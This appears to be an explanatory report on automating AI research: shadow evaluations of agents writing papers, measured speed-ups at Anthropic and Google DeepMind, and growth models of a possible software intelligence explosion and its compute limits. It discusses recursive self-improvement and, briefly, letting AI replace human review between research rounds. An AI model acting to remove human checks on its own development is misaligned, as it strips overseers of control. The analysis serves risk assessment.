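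Neither number is an average over all research decisions, so each is misleading without the other. How often Claude would have the better idea overall depends heavily on how often researchers go astray. Suppose they go astray at one decision in ten and choose well at the other nine. Claude's suggestion would then be better about 24% of the time (10% of 64, plus 90% of 20). Researchers would have to go astray at about two decisions in three for Claude to have the better idea at least half the time. This calculation is rough because it ignores decisions that were neither good nor bad.

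Anthropic included the second set to check whether the judge was biased towards AI. The 20% result suggests it wasn't, because a judge biased towards Claude's suggestions would have preferred them in both sets. The rise from 51% to 64% is evidence of improvement, since both models were tested on the same moments. Claude might give a useful second opinion to a researcher who is stuck, but Anthropic identified the detours with hindsight, and a researcher in the middle of one doesn't know it yet.

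### Two research questions without a score

A research project consists of many such decisions, and early mistakes affect everything that follows. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whole projects with a method called shadow evaluation. The researchers gave an agent the central question of a good paper that wasn't yet public, then had people who wrote that paper grade the result. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

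The study used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model for tables is given data that no longer resembles the data it was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each paper's question for six days, with $3,000 for its own running costs, additional chips for experiments and full access to the web.

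The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. This surprised the team's collaborators, most of whom had predicted the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The original authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own early ideas.

The papers were nonetheless poor. On the conference's scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the paper on personas received a 2 and the paper on tables a 1. The agents had tested good ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them too soon. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the tables project, the agent discarded all six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then argued that no detector of the intended kind could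 work. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who graded its work, called this "a huge leap".

Both agents could have used the remaining time to start again. Across fifteen rounds of review, their own AI reviewer never recommended accepting their drafts. The agents responded to the criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

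The agents failed because they misjudged which evidence was strong enough to settle a question. They did abandon attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and the team found no sign that they had hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers.

The study is very small, covering two questions and five runs, two of which were pilots. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have favoured the approach they had taken themselves. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which they acknowledge. No human researchers were tested under the same conditions, so nobody knows what score a capable researcher new to the topic would have received after six days.

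A stronger model might also do better. The team repeated the experiment on tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, although that agent used up its budget in about two days. Both companies have since released stronger models. METR's judgement tasks from November, which are newer and come from a different team, support the same conclusion. This makes it less likely that the result is limited to two papers or to an older model.

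### Carrying out research and judging it

This gap is partly due to how companies train their models. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check each answer immediately, as it often can in coding and mathematics. It may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, and experts may still disagree, so companies have much less feedback to train on.

AI reviewers might eventually provide the missing check. In the shadow evaluations, they found many of the flaws that the human graders considered most serious, but listed them among many minor complaints, and the agents gave every complaint similar weight. If AI reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, companies could use their verdicts to train agents to do better research. The experiment can't show whether they can, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have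 done just as well.

It is also unclear how much judgement of this kind AI development needs. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental and comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, agents that are excellent at well-defined experiments could do most of the work while a few people choose the goals. Kirgis and colleagues accept that they don't know how much of the work at frontier companies depends on open-ended research. But even incremental work takes some judgement, because someone has to notice when a method succeeds only in the experiment that produced it, as the method behind the agents' 97% result did.

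## Has automation made AI progress faster so far?

Automation has probably made progress faster at Anthropic. Outside evaluators estimate that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and that AI accounts for most of the increase. However, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it found no significant speed-up in its own research.

People use "speed-up" to mean three different things. A speed-up on a task is how much faster one job gets done with AI than without it. A speed-up in a researcher's output covers everything that person does, including reading, meetings and checking. A speed-up in AI progress means that models improve faster than they would have without AI. The speed-up on a task is usually the largest. For example, an agent might write a script twenty times faster than an engineer could, while the engineer gets 50% more done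 in a month and the next model is ready only slightly sooner.

### Amdahl's law

Much of the shrinkage follows from a rule that the computer designer Gene Amdahl set out in 1967 to explain why speeding up one part of a computation can do little for the whole:

speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets. Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI makes 80 of them go ten times faster. Those 80 hours become 8 and the other 20 don't change, so the project takes 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times faster. If AI did its part a hundred times faster, the whole project would go about 4.8 times faster. It could never go more than five times faster, because the other 20 hours would remain even if AI did its part instantly.

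Anthropic had this problem with code review, which became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the code. As a made-up example, suppose a change takes 30 hours to write and 10 to review. If Claude makes the writing ten times faster, the change takes 13 hours instead of 40, and review grows from a quarter of the work to more than three-quarters. Making the writing instantaneous would then save only three more hours, while halving the review time would save five.

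The limit on the overall speedup rises when AI takes over another part of the job. If AI speeds up 90% of the work instead of 80%, the limit goes from five times to ten. Amdahl's law also assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, and they often don't. A researcher who can get a chart in seconds will ask for more charts, which may or may not be useful.

### How much more do researchers get done?

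In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much AI had increased their output. The median answer was a factor of four, though Anthropic thought the true figure was lower.

There are good reasons to agree with Anthropic. To answer the question, people have to imagine how much they would have done without AI, which is hard once they have stopped working that way. They may also count work they would never have bothered to do without AI. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it gave little evidence about the level of risk. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own research on how badly people answer such questions. A poll of 130 people largely fixes the small sample, but their answers may still be unreliable.

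Another approach is to estimate research output from the amount of code engineers merge. Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code per day as they used to. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, assumed that each new line was as good as an older one and applied several standard economic models of how people divide their time. In every model, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with this conclusion.

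Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and each piece of research needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. Even instantaneous coding would free only half their time, so they could at most double their research and the code that goes with it. An eightfold increase in code therefore means they must be using more code for each piece of research, not just doing the same kind of research faster.

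The "more than double" figure rests on the assumption that the additional code is as valuable as the old. That assumption is doubtful, because Anthropic says that its line count overstates the gain in productivity. One participant in the online discussion of Kwa's note also suggested that a team might test many more product ideas and still find good ones about as often as before.

Even a correct figure for researchers' output wouldn't measure AI progress, because progress also depends on experiments, and working faster doesn't give staff more chips to run them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that staff working four times faster would make AI progress about 1.75 times faster. On this estimate, the staff's median answer would imply a large acceleration, but less than a doubling. The paper calls a fourfold productivity gain very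 unlikely and gives a low-confidence guess that the actual gain was about 1.55 times, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone.

### Trials with and without AI

A randomised trial has people work without AI instead of asking them to imagine it. METR ran the best-known one from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them faster.

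That result is now out of date, because the tools were far weaker than today's. The developers also knew their projects very well, which left AI less to contribute. But the gap between what people believed and the measured times is still the main reason to distrust polls like Anthropic's.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February. With AI, tasks took 18% less time among the returning developers, a speed-up of about 1.2 times, and 4% less time among the new ones. Both confidence intervals included no effect, and METR considers the numbers an unreliable measure of how much AI sped up these developers.

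More developers refused to take part in METR's trial because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take a person twenty. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. The trial therefore missed many of the developers and tasks that AI helped most, and METR thinks its estimates of the speedup are probably too low.

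Agents also made time harder to measure. Developers would start an agent on one task and work on another while they waited, so it was unclear how many hours each task had taken. Some said the quality of their work, such as how much documentation or how many tests they wrote, differed depending on whether they could use AI, so the results weren't always comparable. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

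METR has considered several fixes, such as short, well-paid experiments, fixed tasks that everyone attempts, and assigning each person to use AI for everything or for nothing. The last would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but it would deter even more of the people who rely on AI from taking part. None of these designs would directly measure AI progress. Even if they showed that programmers work faster with AI, someone would still have to work out how much sooner the next model arrives as a result.

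### Are the models themselves improving faster?

Researchers can also check whether AI models are improving faster than they used to. They usually do this with a capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch AI's index uses all the scores together to estimate how difficult each benchmark is and how capable each model is, so it can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. Anthropic and OpenAI each have their own index.

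The most thorough study of this kind is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR sent a team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees to Anthropic for eleven weeks. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. It estimated that Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

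METR judged the overall figure to be "around twice", but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Other reasonable ways of handling the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

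The estimate also depends on the starting date. In April 2026, Anthropic calculated that its index had sped up by a factor of 1.86 if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 if it began with Claude Opus 4.6. The second figure covered only about two months, which is too short to show a trend.

METR guesses that perhaps 80% of the acceleration is due to AI, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If the rate has doubled, AI would have raised it to roughly 1.8 times the old rate, and other changes would account for the rest of the increase.

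The index also covers only well-specified tasks, the kind that agents already do best. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning this important limit. Epoch AI found faster progress on three metrics concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and warned that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check. It found no acceleration on another test, WeirdML V2, but had too little early data to be confident.

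Outsiders can't check METR's central conclusion and have to trust its judgement. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster, which is plausible. METR took no payment for the work. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

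Anthropic's public account was more cautious, saying in August that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the company had passed two overall. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The uncertainty is too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so "not yet" was firmer than the evidence allowed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

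### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind found no comparable change in its own work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that people remained involved even where AI was taking over parts of the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

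The 88% figure shows that agents rarely work entirely alone. It is weaker evidence about speed, because "steer or contribute" could cover anything from a week of joint work to one short instruction. The steady index is better evidence about speed, but it doesn't prove that AI made no difference. If improvements get harder to find each year, progress would slow without more effort, and AI may have supplied some of the effort that kept it steady.

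A month later, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The company had just released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks.

The two statements may be compatible, although this one sounds like a reversal. The article uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is much less than a system that designs its own successor. AI can be a major factor in gains that arrive at the usual rate. Frequent releases don't show that progress is faster, since a company can divide the same progress among more models. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer evidence, as the October report was about an earlier model. But an interview is a weaker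 source than a formal assessment, and a company's chief has reasons to make its latest products sound like the start of a new phase.

The measures of output in OpenAI's November report include lines of code, the number of experiments and a capability index. The index comes closest to measuring AI progress, because a company can write more code and run more experiments without getting better models. OpenAI had cautioned in September that overall progress probably lagged behind its measures of activity, such as how much its researchers spend on agents. Even a sharp rise in the index wouldn't show that agents had caused it.

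### Why the cause is hard to isolate

Frontier companies change many things at once. Suppose that in one year a company doubles its chips, hires a third more researchers and gives everyone much better agents, and its models then improve 50% faster. Nobody can tell from this how much the agents contributed, because there is no identical company that got the chips and researchers but not the agents.

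In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers chance, additional compute and AI's help with research as explanations for the jump in capabilities in early 2026. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration at Anthropic. But more spending on experiments, better data or a new training method could also have contributed. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably did influence the acceleration in late 2025. And if progress was unusually slow during the comparison period, before October 2025, a return to normal would look like acceleration.

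Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored above the company's trend. The company credited more compute and organisational investment, not automated research. Without that explanation, the score might have looked like the first effect of automation.

AI can also speed up progress without doing any research. Todd describes a loop in which better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips, which make the next models better. This would work even if people wrote all the code. Todd's article also shows that the combined growth rate of several companies can rise even when no single company is growing faster than before. Combined revenue at frontier companies grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing at 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic at 10 times, so the combined rate rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the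 total. An industry-wide capability trend could accelerate in the same way if a company that had always improved quickly moved into the lead.

### Which measurements would help?

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes 14 metrics for companies, governments and outside researchers to track. About half concern how well people can oversee automated research. The ones below are the most directly related to speed.

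| Measurement | What it would help to show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Trials of people, AI and mixed teams on the same research tasks | Speed-up on tasks | Skilled participants are expensive, and results depend on the tasks |
| Regular staff surveys, by team and type of work | Gains in researchers' output | People misjudge their own productivity |
| Automatic tracking of researchers' time | Which work has become the bottleneck | Privacy |
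| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | Progress in methods, apart from larger training runs | Companies may have to train and test more models |
| Number of researchers, and how compute is divided among activities | Whether more staff or experiments explain the progress | Companies treat the figures as secret |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Whether spending is shifting from people to machines | Chip prices also affect it |

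The fourth comes closest to measuring how fast methods are improving. If a company needs half as much compute this year to reach last year's score, its methods have become twice as efficient, regardless of how many chips it has bought for training. A company that doubled its efficiency every year and then began doing so every six months would have strong evidence that its methods were improving faster. The figures on staff and experiments would then show whether it had just used more people and chips. If those had grown no faster than before, AI would be the most likely explanation.

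Chan and colleagues acknowledge that no single metric is enough. They suggest that companies report the most sensitive metrics to governments in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Some of the data already exists. METR saw estimates of Anthropic's progress in methods and details of its bottlenecks, but couldn't describe them publicly. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

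Better data may not end the disagreement. Toner and colleagues found that experts who expect rapid acceleration and experts who expect a plateau start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so both can explain the same evidence. Someone who thinks judgement and experiments limit progress could accept that Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled and call it a one-time gain from automating the easier work. An expert who expects AI to take over the remaining work too would see the doubling as the start of a much larger increase.

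## Could automated research make progress accelerate, and what would limit it?

If AI systems did all the work of AI research, progress could keep getting faster even with no new chips. The outcome depends mostly on how quickly improvements get harder to find and how well additional research labour can make up for a fixed supply of compute, and nobody has measured either well. Under some published estimates progress would speed up, and under others it would slow down.

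### A model of the feedback loop

Most work on this question adapts a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. Let S be software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work that a company gets from a given amount of compute. If S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers of the same ability. Let R be research effort. The model is:

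growth rate of S = c × R^a × S^(−b)

The constant c sets the overall pace. The exponent a describes how much additional effort helps. If a were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the growth rate, but a is usually lower because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent b describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. If b is 0.5 and software becomes four times as efficient, the same effort produces half the growth rate.

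While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Under full automation, AI systems supply the effort, so with a fixed number of chips R grows in proportion to S. The growth rate of S then varies as S^(a−b), so progress accelerates if a is larger than b and slows if a is smaller. Researchers usually write this as a ratio, r = a/b, called the returns to research, and progress accelerates when r is above 1.

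Suppose a is 0.6 and b is 0.5, so r is 1.2. When software efficiency doubles, further improvements get harder to find, which cuts the growth rate by 29%. But the AI workforce also doubles, which raises the growth rate by 52%. Together, these make growth about 7% faster, so each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. If a is 0.4 instead, r is 0.8. The larger workforce then raises the growth rate by only 32%, too little to offset the 29% cut, so each doubling takes about 7% more time than the last.

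These differences build up slowly. If the first doubling takes six months in both cases, software becomes a thousand times more efficient after almost four years in the accelerating case and seven years in the slowing one. The next doubling would take three months if progress is accelerating and a year if it is slowing.

If the accelerating case continued without limit, efficiency would become infinite after about seven and a half years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this. There is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do, so r must eventually fall below 1. People who predict a "software intelligence explosion", the usual name for the accelerating case, think efficiency could increase greatly before then.

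### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers can't observe a and b directly, but they can estimate their ratio, r, from history. When S grows at a steady rate in the model, R^a rises as fast as S^b, so S doubles a/b times for each doubling of R. This means r is also the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles, and researchers estimate it by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. If effort grows steadily, yearly and cumulative effort give the same estimate.

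*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates r for language models. Each year, efficiency improved by a factor of about 2.5 and the staff of leading AI companies grew by a factor of about 2.4. Dividing the first growth rate by the second gives an r of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

Other estimates come from *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, Forethought, 2025), *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

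| Source | Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Several kinds of software | None | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.1 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Language models | About 1 | None |
| Tadepalli | Language models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.5 |

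Most of the central estimates are above 1, but this is weaker support for acceleration than it looks. The estimates aren't independent, since both Forethought papers draw heavily on the same earlier study. Forethought's upper figure of 4 also depends on judgement. Forethought's best evidence on AI, from computer vision, gave an r of 1.4. It argued that the true value could be up to twice as high because different kinds of improvement multiply each other, and up to twice as high again because efficiency figures miss new abilities.

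Both growth rates are also hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers on language processing as a stand-in for research effort. This leaves out work in other fields that contributed to language models, such as computer vision, to which the technique of residual connections owes much. Counting staff at AI companies would leave out universities. If research outside the companies grew more slowly than research inside them, total effort grew more slowly than the estimates assume, and the true r is higher.

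The figures for efficiency vary even more. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates for language models that range from a 1.5-fold improvement a year, for small models, to a tenfold improvement a year, for all software improvements together. If research effort triples each year, a 1.5-fold improvement gives an r of about 0.4, a threefold improvement gives exactly 1, and a tenfold improvement gives 2.1. The choice of efficiency figure alone can therefore determine whether r is above or below 1.

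Another problem is that many of these figures track the compute needed to train a model to a given level, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much compute each one uses. Tadepalli's main source does measure how efficiently models run, but it covers only a few openly available models over a short period.

### Before AI can do everything

The growth model assumes that AI already does all the research. It also assumes that many weak researchers can replace one strong one. Tadepalli points out that, if so, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

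In Tadepalli's own model, progress therefore accelerates only if software efficiency improves fast enough, as before, and the share of research tasks that only people can do shrinks fast enough. If that share shrinks too slowly, those tasks limit overall progress, as Amdahl's law predicts. If AI takes over more tasks without becoming more efficient, a fixed AI workforce has less capacity for each one.

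Tadepalli estimates how fast the human share is shrinking by combining the growth of METR's time horizons with the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests. On these figures, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. The second condition then holds, with a value of 3.45, well above the required 1. In a simulation that varied all the inputs within their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns that the 49% figure is not the probability of an explosion.

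The result for the human share is probably too optimistic. It is based on the assumption that only a task's length makes it hard for AI, so a longer time horizon automatically brings more of the job within reach. But in the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, agents did days of engineering without trouble and failed because they misjudged their evidence. If the remaining human work consists mostly of such judgements, it may shrink much more slowly than we would expect from time horizons.

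Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's loop, in which people still do much of the work, can already sustain itself. They measure AI ability with Epoch AI's capability index. Tripling software efficiency adds about seven points to the index. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself only if those seven points roughly triple research productivity, or about 15% per point.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Even if AI made Anthropic's staff four times as productive over that period, as their survey answers suggest, the gain would be only 9% per point. With Redwood Research's guess of 1.55 times, the gain would be less than 3% per point. A loop this weak can still speed up progress, but the acceleration would fade if companies stopped adding chips and people. The authors expect the gain per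 point to grow, because recent models have helped researchers much more than early ones did.

### Do more researchers need more chips?

The main objection to a software-only explosion is that researchers learn a great deal from experiments, and experiments need compute. If a company had a million AI researchers but no more chips than before, the researchers would be left waiting for results. The AI researchers also need chips to run on, and those chips can't run experiments at the same time. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

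Economists describe such situations with the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

R = [w × L^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−w) × K^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here L is research labour, K is compute for experiments, and w is the weight given to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. If σ is below 1, adding more of either input eventually stops helping unless the other grows too. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a lack of compute. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes R = L^w × K^(1−w), and more labour always helps, but by less and less.

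With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, the formula simplifies to R = 2 / (1/L + 1/K). If labour and compute both start at 1, research output is 1. With compute fixed, ten times the labour raises output to 1.8, a hundred times the labour raises it to 1.98, and no amount of labour can raise it above 2. Small changes in the elasticity make a large difference, as the table shows for equal weights and fixed compute.

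| Elasticity (σ) | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | No limit |

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Davidson discusses a case like the one with an elasticity of 0.83, where unlimited superintelligent labour would make software progress about 30 times faster. But progress couldn't keep accelerating. Once research effort stops rising, only the S^(−b) term in the growth model still changes the growth rate, and progress slows as improvements get harder to find.

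Compute can prevent acceleration even if it sets no ceiling on progress. Ho and Whitfill consider an elasticity of 1 and estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of the contribution to research. Doubling labour alone then raises research effort by only a third of a doubling, so progress accelerates only if r is above 3, instead of above 1. Their estimate of r for language models is 1.9, which is equivalent to about 0.6 against the original threshold of 1.

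### Attempts to measure the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from the behaviour of four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in that period. Buying far more compute per researcher in response would imply that the two are easy to substitute for each other, while keeping the ratio about the same would imply that research requires both.

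The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute depended on how they measured compute. When they counted raw compute, the elasticity was 2.58, so labour could replace compute fairly easily. They then assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. Such experiments have become more expensive as the models have grown. On this assumption the elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers without adding experiments produces no extra progress.

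The paper doesn't establish which version is right, and its data can't settle the question. There were only 27 observations, one per company per year. The paper had no direct figures for research compute, so it assumed this was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact fraction matters little if it stayed the same, but if it changed over the decade, both results could be wrong. The version with large experiments is especially vulnerable because it treats the number of such experiments as nearly constant.

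The formula also treats staff and compute symmetrically, which gives some reason to doubt that the elasticity for raw compute is very low. With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited compute could at most double the output of a fixed staff, yet companies greatly increased their compute per employee over the decade and still wanted more. This argument doesn't work against the version that uses large experiments instead of raw compute, because the number of large experiments grew far less than raw compute did.

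### Could AI researchers get more from the same chips?

Forethought replies that researchers may not need large experiments. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. If AI researchers could make such predictions generally, they could run a thousand small experiments with the compute needed for one large one.

But companies already use small experiments, and a fixed saving doesn't change the long-run result in Whitfill and Wu's model. Researchers can run more experiments at first, but then they run short again. To keep progress accelerating, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large results from small ones. There is some evidence that this is difficult. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others, who found that many past improvements helped large models much more than small ones. Researchers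 who tested only small models could have missed how valuable those improvements were.

Choosing experiments better would also help. AI researchers could look for bugs before a run begins, spend weeks analysing each result, and stop a run as soon as its outcome is clear. Some of this is routine checking that agents could do well now. The rest depends on judging which ideas are worth testing, which is what current agents do worst.

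A further reply is that more efficient code reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a company needs half the compute to train a model of a given ability, it can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Software improvements would then increase both research labour and the effective supply of compute, and the original condition that r must exceed 1 would apply again.

Whitfill and Wu answer that the same improvement also makes the largest models better. If researchers have to test ideas near the frontier, their experiments must grow as the frontier does, and a company that gives a fixed share of its chips to research can run no more experiments than before. The disagreement is over whether researchers can keep learning from models of a fixed level of ability or must always test ideas on models close to the best. Ho and Whitfill suggest studying this directly, for example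 by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover. Only a company with enough compute for a frontier training run could test whether the results still hold at that scale.

To account for this objection, Forethought lowered its range for r from 1–4 to 0.5–2. It still considered acceleration fairly likely, but progress would slow down at many of the values in the new range.

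### Ideas, training time, data and review

The exponent b is based on the assumption that improvements get harder to find at a smooth rate, but some gains are available only once. For example, researchers have already removed duplicated text from training data and corrected the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Other gains are small at most. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, using the rest can at most double its speed.

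Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the process until another part limits progress. Suppose training spends half its compute on one step and half on another, and AI can improve only the first. Even if the first step needed no compute, training would still use half as much compute as before, and progress would stall until AI could improve the second step.

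Time is a separate limit. Training a frontier model can take months, and its successor can't benefit from the model until that training is finished. Ord calls the time taken by one cycle of the feedback loop the "generation time". If each generation takes three months and doubles software efficiency, efficiency rises 16-fold in a year. If each doubling takes one month instead, the increase is about 4,000-fold.

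Forethought argues that training could keep getting shorter. A company whose training became 30 times more efficient could train a model with ten times the effective compute in a third of the time. Ord thinks training time would eventually reach a minimum. Efficiency would then grow at a very fast but steady rate, unless each generation improved on the last by a larger factor than the one before. Agents can rewrite their own instructions and tools in seconds, but Ord expects the gains from this to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

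Data may limit which abilities improve, because companies have much less training data for tasks where no program can check the answers. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at optimising AI software while its usefulness elsewhere improves slowly. This feedback loop could run for some time, since writing faster training code doesn't require skill in unrelated work such as running a hospital. But if AI research itself depends on judgement that is hard to teach, scarce data would slow the loop too. How much of past progress came from better data is still in dispute. AI systems might help produce the data they need, for instance by designing training exercises.

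Human review also sets a minimum generation time. Suppose a round of research takes 30 days, including ten for people to check the results before the next round starts. Even if AI did everything else instantly, each round would still take ten days. Unlike the chip shortage, this limit is a company's own choice. A company that feared losing its lead could shorten the checks or let AI do them.

### Loops through chips

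Everything so far assumes a fixed number of chips. AI could also help produce more compute, which would relieve the shortage of experiments, but producing more compute this way takes longer than improving software.

In the chip-design loop, AI designs better chips for existing factories to make. The new chips run more AI researchers and more experiments, which lead to better designs. Each round of the loop includes manufacturing the chips and installing them in data centres, so even an instant design wouldn't speed up research immediately.

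In the chip-production loop, AI might develop new manufacturing processes or help companies build and run more chip factories. Ord gives the example of a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on today's chips, and estimates that such a loop would take decades. Companies also need data centres to house the chips. In the United States, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

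Hardware research has had very high returns. Forethought reports that the cost of computing has historically halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, and about five times for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. Both figures may be too high, but they are well above most estimates for software. The chip loops could therefore be stronger than the software loop, though slower. Acceleration from chips would also be easier for outsiders to notice, because it would need new factories and deliveries, while acceleration from software alone could happen inside a company's existing data centres.

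The loops can also add up. Todd's revenue loop also brings in chips, even if AI contributes nothing to chip research. In the framework that Davidson, Halperin and others developed and Cunningham and colleagues use, progress accelerates if the combined strength of all the loops is above 1. In a made-up example, a 1% improvement in AI eventually leads to a further 0.7% through better software and 0.4% through additional chips. Neither loop could sustain an acceleration alone, but their combined strength of 1.1 could, though the acceleration would still have to wait for the chips.

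### Which assumptions matter most

People who expect rapid acceleration and people who expect a slowdown can use the same growth model. They differ in what they put into it:

| Question | Assumption behind fast conclusions | Assumption behind slow conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| How fast does software efficiency improve for a given rise in effort? | Faster than effort grows | Slower than effort grows |
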